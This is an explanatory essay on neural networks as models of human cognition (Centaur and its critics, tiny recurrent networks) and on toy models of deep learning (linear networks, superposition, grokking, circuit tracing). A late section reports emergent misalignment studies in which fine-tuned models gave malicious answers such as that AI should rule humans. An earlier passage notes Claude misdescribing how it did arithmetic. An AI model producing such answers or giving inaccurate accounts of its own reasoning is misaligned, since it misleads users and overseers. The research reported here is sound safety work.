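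Natural behaviour can also have more than one possible mechanism. Zheng and colleagues tested mutant mice that lack the neocortex and hippocampus, the brain areas that scientists often think are responsible for this kind of learning. The mutants explored less efficiently and so learned later, but they still learned the route and remembered it for weeks. Observing only ordinary mice in the maze could not have shown that mice can learn the route without these areas.

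In photographs of animals, almost everything shaped like a cat also has fur. A person or program that recognises cats in ordinary photographs might therefore be using the shape, the fur or both, and more photographs of the same kind won't show which. Researchers have made pictures of cats with elephant skin to separate the two. Carvalho and Lampinen recommend this method because it deliberately changes one thing while keeping much of the variety of real images, even though such cats don't exist.

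## Neural networks as models of human cognition

Most psychological models take the identity of each stimulus as input. In a model of how people learn which picture earns a reward, for example, the input is just "picture 1" or "picture 2". A neural network trained on labelled photographs starts from the brightness and colour of each point, and it can name the animal in a photograph it wasn't trained on. Networks can therefore do natural tasks that a model with three or four parameters can't.

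It is hard to place such a network among Levins's three virtues. It is precise, because every weight has an exact value, and general, because it accepts any photograph. Its realism is harder to judge. A typical artificial unit computes

output = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*),

where the *x*s are its inputs, the *w*s are weights and *b* is a constant. A real nerve cell fires in pulses, has branches that do some processing of their own, and responds to many different chemicals. A large network is also opaque. Its makers can print out all its weights and still not know how it recognises a cat, which is a case of Bonini's paradox.

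### Two accounts of what networks share with brains

The philosopher Catherine Stinson defends the use of unrealistic units in "From Implausible Artificial Neurons to Idealized Cognitive Models" (2020). On her view, researchers can learn about a brain from a network if both are examples of the same general kind of mechanism, and idealising the units helps show what mechanisms of that kind have in common. Suppose a researcher stores a hundred faces in a network by slightly changing many shared connections. If she deletes a tenth of the connections, the network will usually get a little worse at all the faces instead of losing ten of them. This follows from how the network stores the faces and hardly depends on what the units are made of. The same should be true of a brain that spreads each memory over many shared connections, but biologists have to find out separately whether brains do this.

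Cameron Buckner's "Empiricism without Magic" (2018) describes one such mechanism in the convolutional networks used to recognise photographs. Some units respond to a small pattern, such as an edge, at one place in the picture. Others output the largest response from several neighbouring pattern units. If three neighbours respond to a cat's whisker with 0, 0.9 and 0.1, the unit above them outputs 0.9. If the cat moves slightly and the responses become 0, 0.1 and 0.9, it still outputs 0.9. After many such layers, the network's response to a cat depends much less on the cat's position and pose.

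Buckner thinks this is roughly how a mind could get from particular cats to a general idea of a cat, which philosophers such as Locke and Hume struggled to explain. He also thinks the visual cortex does something similar. Some of its cells respond to an edge in one place, and others respond to an edge anywhere within a small region.

Both accounts allow a researcher to ignore many of the ways a network differs from people, as long as she can say which mechanism they share and give evidence that people have it. Buckner can cite cells in the visual cortex as evidence, but researchers who train networks on people's choices often have no evidence beyond those choices.

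### Centaur

On 2 July 2025, *Nature* published two articles about networks trained on choices. Li Ji-An and Marcelo Mattar co-wrote both, but the networks are very different. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a language model that they hope will lead to the kind of unified theory Newell wanted.

Researchers rewrote 160 psychological experiments as plain text, covering more than 60,000 people and 10 million choices. Each transcript contains one person's whole session. For example, it might describe two slot machines and then report that the person pressed J and won 40 points, then pressed F and won 12. The researchers started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with about 70 billion weights. They kept those weights fixed and added roughly 100 million new ones, about 0.15 per cent as many. They then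 adjusted the new weights so that the model assigned higher probability to the choices people had made.

The researchers trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. They compared it with the original Llama and with 14 existing cognitive and statistical models. A model's score is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the choice the person made. Lower scores are better, and a model that gives 0.5 to each of two options scores 0.69. The percentages in the table are the average scores converted back into probabilities.

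| Test | Centaur | Llama | Existing cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the same experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | No comparison |

Centaur beat the existing models in all but one of the experiments that had a comparison. The last three rows show the more demanding tests, because Centaur's training data did not include those experiments.

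The comparison favours Centaur in one respect, which may explain part of its lead. Binz and colleagues gave each existing model a single set of parameters for all participants, so a slow learner and a fast learner got the same learning rate. Centaur's input includes everything a person has done so far in the session, so its predictions for the two learners can differ after a few choices.

In a case study, Binz and colleagues looked at an experiment in which people chose between two products that four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated good or bad. They asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. One of its suggestions was that people pick the product with more good ratings, and follow the most reliable expert only if there is a tie. The researchers fitted the simpler models to each person separately, and this rule fitted better than the three strategies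 in the original study, but much worse than Centaur.

The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted and the rule did not. In these, people had chosen a product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers therefore replaced the rule with a weighted average of two scores, one that counts good ratings and one that gives more value to ratings from more reliable experts. Suppose only the best of four experts likes product A, and only the two least reliable like B. The first score is 1 for A and 2 for B. The second values the experts' ratings at 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, from most to least reliable, so it is 1 for A and 0.375 for B. If the first score has a weight of 0.3 and the second 0.7, the average is 1 for A and about 0.86 for B, and the model predicts that people will usually choose A. This model fitted the choices as well as Centaur did,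 and a reader can see how it works.

Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur's internal activity with brain scans. It predicted the scans better than Llama's did for 94 people doing one of the tasks, but its advantage was barely detectable for five people reading sentences. Neither result shows how Centaur arrives at its predictions, a question the researchers leave to future work.

### Networks small enough to read

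In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) trained a separate network for each animal or person, on one task at a time. The units in a recurrent network carry their activity over from one trial to the next, so each unit's activity is a number that summarises past trials. The network takes as input the last choice, where it led and whether it earned a reward, and outputs the probability of each possible next choice.

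The animals were monkeys, rats and mice. In their simplest task, one of two options was rewarded more often, and which one changed without warning. The human data came from three somewhat harder tasks, each with 918 to 1,961 people. The researchers compared the networks with more than 30 existing models on the animal data and more than ten on the human data.

Networks with only one to four units predicted the animals' choices better than all the existing models. Networks with 5 to 20 units predicted people's choices best, but even those with two to four units did better than existing models that kept track of the same number of quantities.

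Even a network with one or two units has 40 to 80 adjustable weights, whereas existing models have 2 to 10 parameters. The researchers therefore tested every model on trials they had not used to fit it. They also fitted networks to choices made by simple computer models. The networks predicted these choices as well as the models that had made them, and the best network had as many changing quantities as the model that had made the choices.

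Because of their extra weights, the networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per individual to outperform the existing models, as expected from the bias-variance trade-off. The people had completed only 150 to 200 trials each, so the researchers first trained a large network on everyone's choices and then trained a small network for each person to reproduce the large network's predictions.

A network with two units has only two changing numbers, so the researchers could map every state it might be in, with arrows showing where the next trial would take it. In the standard model of learning by trial and error, when a monkey chooses an option and gets nothing, the value of that option falls towards zero. In one monkey's network, it drifted towards the value of the other option instead. If the monkey valued the left option at 0.2 and the right at 0.6, then chose left and got nothing, the value of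 the left option would rise, perhaps to 0.3. When the researchers added this drift to the standard model, its predictions became nearly as good as the network's.

In another task, each option usually led to one place and occasionally to another. After finding a reward in the less likely place, several of the rats and mice had little preference for either option. None of the existing models predicted this, and animals with a stronger effect tended to do better at the task.

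These are new claims about animals that other researchers can test. Centaur applies to far more experiments, since anyone can use it on a new one by describing it in words, but it does not supply a rule like the drift. In the case study, the researchers used Centaur to find the choices their rule had missed, then worked out the better rule themselves. Ji-An and colleagues accept that their method may be hard to extend to more complex tasks.

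### Centaur without its instructions

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) tested whether Centaur's predictions depend on understanding the task. In the transcripts of the four tasks on which it had done best, they removed the instructions, removed everything except the string of choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to always output J.

Centaur did worse under all three conditions than with the original text. But it still beat the existing cognitive models on all four tasks with no instructions or with the false ones, and on two tasks with only the string of choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues. They report that Xie and Zhu had already found that Centaur did much better than the cognitive models when crucial information was missing from the instructions.

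A person's earlier choices can help predict their next one. Suppose someone repeats their previous choice 80 per cent of the time. A model that always assigns a probability of 0.8 to a repeat and 0.2 to a switch will score 0.50 on average, with no information about the task. The existing models averaged 0.56 across the experiments. The tasks differ, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but a model can score well without any understanding of what people are trying to do.

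The instruction to output J is a less convincing test. The researchers trained Centaur to predict what people do, and the altered transcript still showed a person who sometimes pressed the other key. A human observer asked to predict that person's next choice might also ignore the instruction.

In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute points out that Liu and Ding tested only four tasks, but he thinks that was enough to shift the burden of proof. The Centaur team had not replied to Live Science's questions about the findings when it published the article.

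Another criticism is that a model can predict a person's next choice without behaving like a person. The model that predicts people will repeat their choices does fairly well because it has a real person's last choice to copy. When it makes every choice itself, it presses one button about five times in a row and then switches, regardless of which button gives rewards. Binz and colleagues had run Centaur by itself in three experiments and found that it behaved much like people. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found that the behaviour it generated differed systematically from people's, even though its predictions were accurate.

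Centaur also lacks some basic human limits. Most people can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. According to Bowers (2025), Centaur sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly. Centaur had predicted people's performance on ordinary memory tests well, but if it had done so by sharing their limited memory, it would have failed on the long lists too.

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of one of Centaur's tasks without training them on it. These models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and in some cases the difference was not statistically significant. They could also match Centaur's resemblance to brain scans. This makes it harder to argue that Centaur's fit to people's choices or its resemblance to brain scans comes from a specifically human way of thinking acquired in training.

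*Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that even a model that behaved like people in all these tests might not explain anything about human cognition. Binz and colleagues partly anticipated this objection by describing turning Centaur into a theory as the next step. They also suggested using Centaur to try out experiments before running them on people.

*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) takes up a similar idea. AI agents developed theories using experiments in which Centaur simulated 25 participants, and the researchers then tested the theories on ten experiments with real people. They report that such theories can generalise to humans. If so, Centaur can help researchers find a theory even if it is not a good model of the mind, because they still test the theory on real people.

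### Prediction and mechanism in vision

Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues had already made a similar argument about vision in "Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision" (2023). They object to ranking networks by how well the networks predict people's responses and brain activity across large sets of images. A network can rank highly by recognising a cat from its fur, whereas people recognise it from its shape.

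Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested people and networks on pictures that gave one object the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People classified the pictures by shape instead of texture about 96 per cent of the time, while a standard network did so only 22 per cent of the time. Bowers and colleagues want more experiments like this, in which researchers change one feature at a time to test a hypothesis about how people see.

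Supporters of the rankings replied that their critics had offered no better model, and that anyone can add new experiments to the tests. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023) gave a more moderate reply in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, arguing that networks change quickly and often overcome their current limitations. They also think a good model should explain as well as predict. Results on texture support their point about change, since a much larger network tested in 2023 went by shape rather than texture in about 87 per cent of cases. But this doesn't show that the larger network recognises shapes as people do. For example, people see sharply only in an area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length, while most networks process the whole picture at the same sharpness.

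Carvalho and Lampinen describe a case in which a network was useful despite such differences. Researchers disagreed about whether people need the medial temporal lobe, a part of the brain best known for its role in memory, to pick the odd one out of several objects. Some had found that damage there affected people's performance only with "complex" objects, and others had found no such pattern. Bonnen and colleagues ran the pictures from the earlier experiments through trained vision networks. They found that people needed this part of the brain when the network's activity wasn't enough to identify the odd one out, but not otherwise. The earlier researchers had meant different things by "complex", and because the network could process the actual pictures, Bonnen and colleagues could replace the word with a measurement.

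### Whether harder tasks leave fewer solutions

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins give a general reason to expect networks and brains to become more alike. Their *contravariance principle*, set out in the second part of "Explanatory Models in Neuroscience" (2024), is that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it. So if a network and a brain can both do a very difficult task, they are more likely to do it in similar ways than if the task were easy.

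Sorting a list shows how this could work. One method repeatedly compares neighbouring items and swaps any that are in the wrong order. Another sorts small groups and merges them. A computer can sort ten names instantly with either method. For a million names, the first method needs up to 500 billion comparisons, which take about eight minutes at a billion comparisons per second. The second needs about 20 million, which take about a fiftieth of a second. A computer that has only one second therefore can't rely on the first method.

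But several fast sorting methods remain, and they work quite differently from one another. A computer 1,000 times faster could also use the swapping method, so the number of possible methods depends on the resources available. Chess is hard for both people and machines, yet Deep Blue reached Kasparov's level by examining about 200 million positions per second, which no person could do. The principle is therefore more convincing when the network and the person have similar limits on time, memory and experience. Centaur's task of choosing between slot machines is easy, so even a very good fit rules out few mechanisms.

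### Whether anyone could learn a mind from data

Iris van Rooij and colleagues argue in "Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" (2024) that no one can feasibly create a human-like system by training it on human behaviour. They imagine an engineer working under ideal conditions, who collects pairs consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. She has to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that chooses human-like behaviour in new situations with a probability of at least

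chance + ε,

where ε is a margin that may be small but must not be negligible. They prove that this is intractable, given these assumptions:

1. The engineer's data are free of errors, she can collect as much as she has time for, and she may use any learning method.
2. Human thinking is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists.
3. A method is feasible only if the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of a situation's description.
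4. A large class of famously hard problems has no feasible solution, even for a computer that makes random choices. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

The proof shows that a feasible method for the engineer's task would also solve one of these hard problems: distinguishing data that a short program can predict perfectly from data that no short program can predict better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the AI systems people build in the near future will at best be decoys, which look human-like without being so. They think AI can still help psychologists work out what their theories imply.

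Michael Guerzhoy argues in "Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning Is Intractable" (2024) that the proof assumes, without justification, that the pairs of situations and behaviour could follow almost any pattern. If everyone scrambled their answers with the same secret code, for example, a short program containing the key could reproduce the answers perfectly, but an engineer without the key could collect examples for centuries and still do no better than chance. The theorem shows that no feasible method can cope with every such pattern, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the hard ones.

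Guerzhoy sees two barriers to repairing the proof. Someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to establish which patterns human behaviour follows. They would also have to account for each learning method favouring some patterns over others, possibly including the ones people follow.

This objection seems correct, although it doesn't show that learning a human-like system is feasible. Children learn to behave like the people around them from a limited number of examples, but they start with human brains. Centaur's predictions are good evidence that people's choices in simple experiments have patterns a model can learn. They are much weaker evidence about a conversation or a working day, where a person has far more options than pressing one of two keys.

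## Simplified models of machine learning systems

Some researchers want to understand a neural network for its own sake, whether or not it resembles a person. They can record and change anything inside it, as they can in a simulated brain.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that networks are hard to understand because they are complex, so toy models are useful even though the networks themselves are so accessible. Engineers know the rule that changes the weights during training, because they wrote it. But the rule acts on billions of weights at once, and the change in each depends on the others and on the data.

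### A network that only adds and multiplies

The most fully worked-out toy model is the *deep linear network*, whose units compute only weighted sums. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) calculates how such a network learns when it has one layer of units between its input and output.

Suppose the network is given a canary, a salmon, an oak or a rose as input, and learns to predict whether that item can move, fly or swim, and whether it has bark or petals. The singular value decomposition, a standard method from linear algebra, separates the links between items and properties into distinct patterns. One pattern distinguishes animals from plants, another the canary from the salmon, and another the oak from the rose. Each pattern has a strength *s*, which is larger if the pattern accounts for more of the data.

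From suitable starting weights, the network learns each pattern independently, so it is enough to follow one. The signal passes through a weight *p* into the middle layer and a weight *q* out of it, which gives the learned pattern a strength of *a* = *pq*. The error is ½(*s* − *pq*)², and training moves each weight in the direction that reduces it:

τ d*p*/d*t* = *q*(*s* − *pq*)

τ d*q*/d*t* = *p*(*s* − *pq*)

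Here τ sets the pace of learning. The rate of change of *a* is *q* d*p*/d*t* + *p* d*q*/d*t*, so

τ d*a*/d*t* = (*p*² + *q*²)(*s* − *a*).

If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal. Then *p*² and *q*² are both the same as *a*, and

τ d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*).

Ecologists use an equation of the same form for a population that grows up to a limit. Growth is slow at first because *a* is tiny, and slow again at the end because little is left to learn. The time it takes to get from a starting strength *a*₀ to a strength *a* is

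*t* = (τ/2*s*) ln[*a*(*s* − *a*₀) / (*a*₀(*s* − *a*))].

The table gives these times, in units of τ, for two patterns that both start at 0.001. The last column is for a network with no middle layer, which follows the simpler equation τ d*a*/d*t* = *s* − *a*.

| Share of the pattern learned | Strong pattern (*s* = 4) | Weak pattern (*s* = 1) | No middle layer, either pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 | 2.35 | 0.11 |
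| 50% | 1.04 | 3.45 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 1.31 | 4.55 | 2.30 |

When the network has learned 90 per cent of the strong pattern, it has learned only about 1.4 per cent of the weak one. Smaller starting weights make the steps look more sudden. If *a* starts at a millionth, the strong pattern reaches the halfway point at time 1.90 instead of 1.04, but it still takes 0.55 to go from 10 to 90 per cent. Without the middle layer, the network learns both patterns at the same rate, with no long wait.

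### Animals before birds

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) applied this result to how children learn. Children generally learn broad distinctions, such as between animals and plants, before finer ones, such as between birds and fish. Their ideas can also change little for long periods and then reorganise quickly. To imitate a world with such categories, the researchers generated data from an artificial family tree, in which properties occasionally change along the branches. Broader distinctions always have greater strength in such data, so a network with a middle layer learns them first.

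The model also predicts a temporary mistake. Once the network has learned that a salmon is an animal, it predicts more strongly that a salmon can fly, because one of the two animals in its training data can fly and neither plant can. The mistake disappears when the network learns to separate birds from fish. Children also sometimes believe things that nobody has told them, such as that worms have bones. Saxe and colleagues prove that a network without a middle layer never makes this kind of temporary mistake.

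The model's match with children is only qualitative, and it needed extra assumptions to reproduce one well-known finding. People name things most readily at a middle level, saying "bird" sooner than "animal" or "robin". Data from the simple family tree always favour the broadest category. To favour the middle level, Saxe and colleagues had to assume that different categories at that level are actively unlike each other. They also point out that the naming experiments mostly involve people older than these children, so the results need not conflict with the findings in children.

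Making a network linear greatly limits what it can represent. Suppose two switches control a staircase light, which is on when exactly one switch is up. A linear network that correctly outputs 1 when either switch alone is up must output 2 when both are up, because it can only add. The correct output is 0. More layers don't help, since a chain of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. For the same reason, a linear network can't represent a fact that depends on context, or who did what to whom.

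The order of learning seems to depend less on linearity. Saxe and colleagues trained a network with curved responses on the same kind of data, and it learned the patterns in much the same way, though they warned that the similarity probably depends on the problem. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* cites later work where nonlinear networks often learned simpler functions before more complex ones. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) uses linear networks as modules in a theory of networks whose units set negative values to zero.

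### More features than dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, uses a toy model to explain why a single unit in a real network often responds to several unrelated things. In the model, a network has to squeeze many features through a narrow middle layer and then recover them. Elhage and colleagues called it *superposition* when features share dimensions.

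A network with two features, each either 0 or 1, and one middle unit illustrates the idea. The middle unit computes *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the two outputs are max(0, *h*) and max(0, −*h*). The network recovers either feature perfectly when it is present alone, but when both are present they cancel and both outputs are 0.

This is worthwhile only if the features are rare enough. If each is present with probability *p*, independently of the other, sharing gives an expected squared error of 2*p*². If the network instead keeps the first feature and always outputs the average for the second, the error is *p*(1 − *p*). For features present 1 per cent of the time, sharing gives an error of 0.0002 and not sharing gives 0.0099. The two errors are equal when *p* is one third, and above that not sharing is better.

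Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real networks, but called their results on the geometry of features and on how learning proceeds "much more uncertain". Later work on language models has partly supported them. Researchers built *sparse autoencoders*, which represent a network's activity at each moment using a few items from a long list of learned features. In 2024, Anthropic used one to find millions of features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers turned that feature up, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer.

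*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) tested the prediction that if a network stores far more features than it has dimensions, doubling its width should roughly halve the interference between them. This follows from the fact that the squared overlap between two random directions in *m* dimensions averages 1/*m*. The paper reports that the error of several families of open language models falls with width at about this rate. This is better evidence of superposition than a list of recognisable features, although other theories also explain why error falls so regularly as models grow.

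In the simplest toy model, features occur independently and each has its own direction. Real features are correlated, and some need more than one direction. Joshua Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions.

Thomas Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders find features that score as interpretable even in networks with random weights, so a readable feature is weak evidence of something the network has learned. In the same year, a team at Google DeepMind found that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and made research on them a lower priority. Superposition could still be true, since a network could store features in shared dimensions that sparse autoencoders fail to separate correctly.

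### Adding on a circle

Another toy model is the one-layer transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). It is a small version of the networks used in language models, and it learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, so the answer is 13.

The network soon got every training example right while failing on nearly all new ones. Much later, its accuracy on new examples rose abruptly, which researchers call *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues then worked out the network's method from its weights. The network turns each number into a rotation, so 55 becomes 55/113 of a full turn and 71 becomes 71/113. Together these rotations make one full turn and 13/113 of another, which gives the answer 13. On a single circle, 13 and 14 are almost in the same place. The network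 therefore uses several circles with the numbers in different orders, and only the right answer fits well on all of them.

Once the researchers knew the network's method, they could measure how much of it was present earlier in training. The rotations had developed gradually while accuracy on new examples was still low. That accuracy jumped when the network removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the rotations. The deep linear network's early progress is also hidden. While *a* is small, it grows by a constant percentage per unit of time, so its logarithm rises steadily even when the network seems to be learning nothing.

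Vikrant Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between memorising the training examples and learning a general method. Training pushed the network towards small weights, and memorising requires larger weights as the number of examples grows, while the general method does not. The researchers predicted that a network that had already grokked would return to memorising if trained further on few enough examples. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), experiments confirmed this.

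The algorithm is less general than it first seemed. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes later work in which some networks learned the same task by a different method, which researchers named "Pizza" to distinguish it from the rotation-based "Clock". Networks that add ordinary multi-digit numbers handle the digits in separate streams. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that the mathematics of the original solution is specific to modular addition.

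In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark nevertheless found something similar in three language models with 6 to 8 billion weights. These models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line for size, and seem to add partly by rotation. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had concluded that language models do arithmetic using many rules of thumb, such as one that responds when the answer lies in a certain range. Both descriptions could be partly true of the same model.

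Grokking is harder to transfer to large language models. The small network saw the same few thousand sums thousands of times, while a large model sees most of its training text a few times at most, so it has little chance to memorise everything first. Its average error also tends to fall smoothly. *thoughts on learning mechanics*, a commentary on Simon and colleagues, describes the idea that a smooth curve could hide many small jumps, each in a separate ability, much as an average over several people can hide sudden learning.

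Researchers would also have trouble looking for such jumps in large models this way. Nanda and colleagues could measure half-formed rotations because they already knew the method the trained network used, but nobody knows the methods behind most of what a large model does.

### Tracing a computation in Claude

In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025), Anthropic's researchers directly investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's smaller commercial models, works. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered Austin. When they replaced these features with ones for California, it answered Sacramento. The model had apparently worked out the state first and then looked up its capital.

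They also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimates the rough size of the answer, while another determines the last digit, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. Finding the last digit is addition modulo 10, but the features seem to act more like entries in a table than like rotations. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one, so its explanation was poor evidence of the method it had used.

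Studying a toy model trained only on addition would probably not have revealed this mixture of methods, and could not have revealed the false explanation. Direct study is clearly better for finding out what a particular system does.

But the researchers traced these steps through a *replacement model*, because too many of Claude's own units respond to several unrelated things. They trained this model to stand in for part of the original, using about 30 million features, few of them active at once. They also held fixed the part of the network that selects which earlier words to draw on, so their account does not explain that selection. The replacement model predicted the same next word as the original about half the time, and the researchers felt they had gained satisfactory insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

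The replacement model is also an idealisation. It relies on the assumption from *Toy Models of Superposition* that a network's activity is a combination of a few features from a very long list. Its makers could test the steps they found by changing the original model, as they did with Texas. This is a strong check on those steps, but it can't reveal steps the replacement model left out.

### Scaling down a strange effect

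Researchers can also simplify by reproducing an effect in a smaller network. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, a large model from OpenAI, to write computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should rule over humans. They called this *emergent misalignment*.

OpenAI does not let outsiders inspect the weights of GPT-4o, so Edward Turner and colleagues reproduced the effect in smaller, openly available models, using training data such as bad medical and risky financial advice. They also simplified the training. For example, a researcher can adjust a table of weights with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns by adding the product of one column and one row, which requires learning only 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. Each pattern in the deep linear network is also the product of one column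 and one row.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment on a model with 14 billion weights. After training on risky financial advice, the model gave harmful answers to some of eight harmless questions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used a wider test of 168 questions outside the subject of the training and found misaligned answers in 26.8 per cent of cases after medical training, 34.5 per cent after financial training and 27.3 per cent after training on dangerous sports advice. The main effect therefore doesn't depend on GPT-4o or on computer code.

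Other features of the effect were less stable. Rao and colleagues trained their misaligned model on good financial advice, and it seemed to recover after only 40 examples. It stayed aligned even when they trained it on the bad advice again. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the recovered model again.

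Turner and colleagues also reported a sharp turn in the direction of the weight changes at about the time the behaviour changed. Rao and colleagues saw a similar turn around the 200th step of the first round of training, but not in later rounds, even though the behaviour changed in those rounds too. It is therefore doubtful that the turn is a general sign of misalignment.

The smaller model made these checks practical, and they separated a fairly robust effect from details that depended on the data. They do not show that misalignment has the same internal cause in GPT-4o. Testing that would require access to GPT-4o's weights.

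### Whether solvable cases add up to a theory

Simon and colleagues believe that cases like the deep linear network are the beginning of a general theory, which they call *learning mechanics*. It would predict averages, such as a network's error or the overall course of its training, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule.

One simplified model treats training as a ball moving in a bowl. With a step size η and a bowl of curvature *k*, each step multiplies the ball's distance from the bottom by 1 − η*k*. If η is 0.1 and *k* is 15, the distance is multiplied by −0.5, so the ball overshoots the bottom but gradually settles there. If *k* is 25, the distance is multiplied by −1.5, and the ball swings further out each time. The swings grow whenever *k* is above 2/η, which is 20 in this example. When researchers train real networks on all their data at every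 step, the sharpest curvature often rises to about 2/η and then stays near it. The bowl model predicts this value correctly but wrongly implies that training should fail beyond it. Theorists later explained why training continues by including changes in curvature in the model, where the swings push the weights towards flatter regions.

Another idealisation that can mislead is the assumption that each layer of a network has infinitely many units. Its consequences depend on how theorists take the limit. In the first version, each weight hardly moves during training, and the network never develops new internal features. The mathematics is exact, but it often overestimates how much data real networks need. If theorists shrink the network's output more as they add units, the features do change.

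This work also had a practical result. With the usual settings, the best step size shrinks as a network gets wider. Greg Yang and colleagues worked out how to scale the settings so that the best step size stays nearly constant. Engineers can then find a good step size on a small network and use it on a large one, where trials are far more expensive.

*quick paper review*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that such applications are too few to support the confident title of Simon and colleagues' article. It accepts that the scaling of step sizes is a notable exception, but says engineers could have found it by experiment or with a simple toy model. It also reports that engineers its author has talked to say academic theory has not helped them with large language models. Finally, it objects that learning mechanics does not try to explain which algorithm a particular network has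 learned, and so would not amount to a theory of deep learning even if it succeeded.

The same author regards the toy models of superposition as arguably more productive than all the rest of deep learning theory, because at least one leading company uses methods derived from them in its products. The mathematics in these models is also much simpler than in the rest of the theory. Their usefulness is a reason to build toy models, but it gives little support to the hope that such models will combine into one theory.

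A commenter on the post suggests instead that if sophisticated theories of learning explain so little about the best models, the important structure may be in the data. Every solvable case, such as the family tree of animals and plants, drastically simplifies the data. The author replies that data can't be the whole explanation, because a rock learns nothing from any amount of text. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of the data and a theory of learning are both necessary, and admit that no existing framework covers deep nonlinear networks in general. In response to impatience, they point out that most sciences took decades to mature and that large networks are recent.

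The case for theories of particular aspects of training is already good, but the case for a general theory is mostly a forecast. A language model's error falls as its size, training data and computing power increase, following simple formulas whose exponents researchers currently find by training many models and fitting a curve. Simon and colleagues argue that the case for a general theory would be stronger if a theory could calculate these exponents beforehand from measurements of the data and the design of the network. To do so, it would have to describe many features of both correctly.
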